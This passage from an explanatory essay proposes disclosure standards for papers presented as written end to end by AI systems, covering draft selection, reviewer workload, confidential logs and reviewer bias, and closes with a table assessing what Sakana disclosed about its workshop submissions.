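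A team could also submit its favourite draft and a random one from the same pool, without telling reviewers which is which. Over enough pairs, the difference in scores would show how much selection helped. Nobody has done this, as far as the published accounts of the main cases show.

### Costs, secrets and biased reviewers

The obvious objection is that reviewers already have too much work. TMLR's submissions tripled in a year, according to 机器之心, and the journal now rejects about 53% of them without review, up from 6% in 2023. Thirty extra papers with three reviews each would add 90 reviews, probably of mostly weak papers. Companies could instead pay reviewers outside the conference, although those reviewers might judge differently. The other five items require no extra reviews. Reading the logs would take time, but organisers could audit a random subset, as TMLR plans to interview only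 some authors.

Companies may also object that logs and prompts contain trade secrets. This is a fair reason not to publish everything, but disclosing that a company chose one paper from 24, or that its staff wrote the rebuttal, reveals very little about its technology. Luo and colleagues want authors to submit logs and code to the journal or conference, which could keep sensitive parts confidential. A company that refuses even confidential submission can still publish its paper, but it shouldn't expect outsiders to believe that the system worked alone.

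Reviewers may mark a paper down if they know an AI system wrote it. To avoid this, Sakana's workshop did not tell reviewers which papers were AI-generated. Organisers could likewise withhold the full declaration until the reviews are in. TMLR similarly plans to make its statements about authors' research public only when it reveals the authors' names. A separate auditor could check the logs in the meantime.

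The full disclosure standard, including records of discarded drafts, is for people who want readers to draw conclusions about the AI system. This may seem unfair, since human authors don't have to provide such records, but human authors rarely claim that nobody helped them. A researcher who used AI as a tool and doesn't claim that it produced the paper end to end could reasonably give a much shorter declaration.

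Dishonest authors could still leave things out. Skuse only had to delete some text and add his name. Time-stamped logs would make lying harder, because someone would have to remove the failed runs from several records without leaving gaps. But a team could still run the system on another computer and report only the second batch.

### Sakana's experiment as an example

Sakana has published enough to fill in most of the standard for its workshop experiment:

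| Item | What Sakana's team has disclosed | What is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 161 ideas, 30 runs and 37 write-ups | Which run produced each write-up |
| Selection | Filters at all three stages; the names of the people who read and evaluated the papers | The criteria for the final choice differ between accounts |
| Edits and instructions | No edits to the manuscripts; detailed prompts for the workshop; human choice of data for the pest paper | Whether people asked for repeated experiments after seeing results |
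| Rebuttal | None | Nothing |
| Number of submissions | Three, agreed with the organisers; no other venues | Nothing |
| Sample | Three hand-picked papers | Reviews of a random sample or the other 34 write-ups |

This is a better record than Autoscience or Intology has provided, and the team deserves credit for publishing it. Its biggest weakness is the sample size, which the team couldn't have increased alone because the organisers had agreed to only three papers.

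The team could still have explained the selection in the opening paragraph of its March 2025 announcement, with a few sentences such as: "We chose three ideas from 161, and our system wrote 37 papers from them. We submitted three of the papers without editing them, and reviewers scored one above the workshop's acceptance threshold. We withdrew it before the organisers made a final decision."
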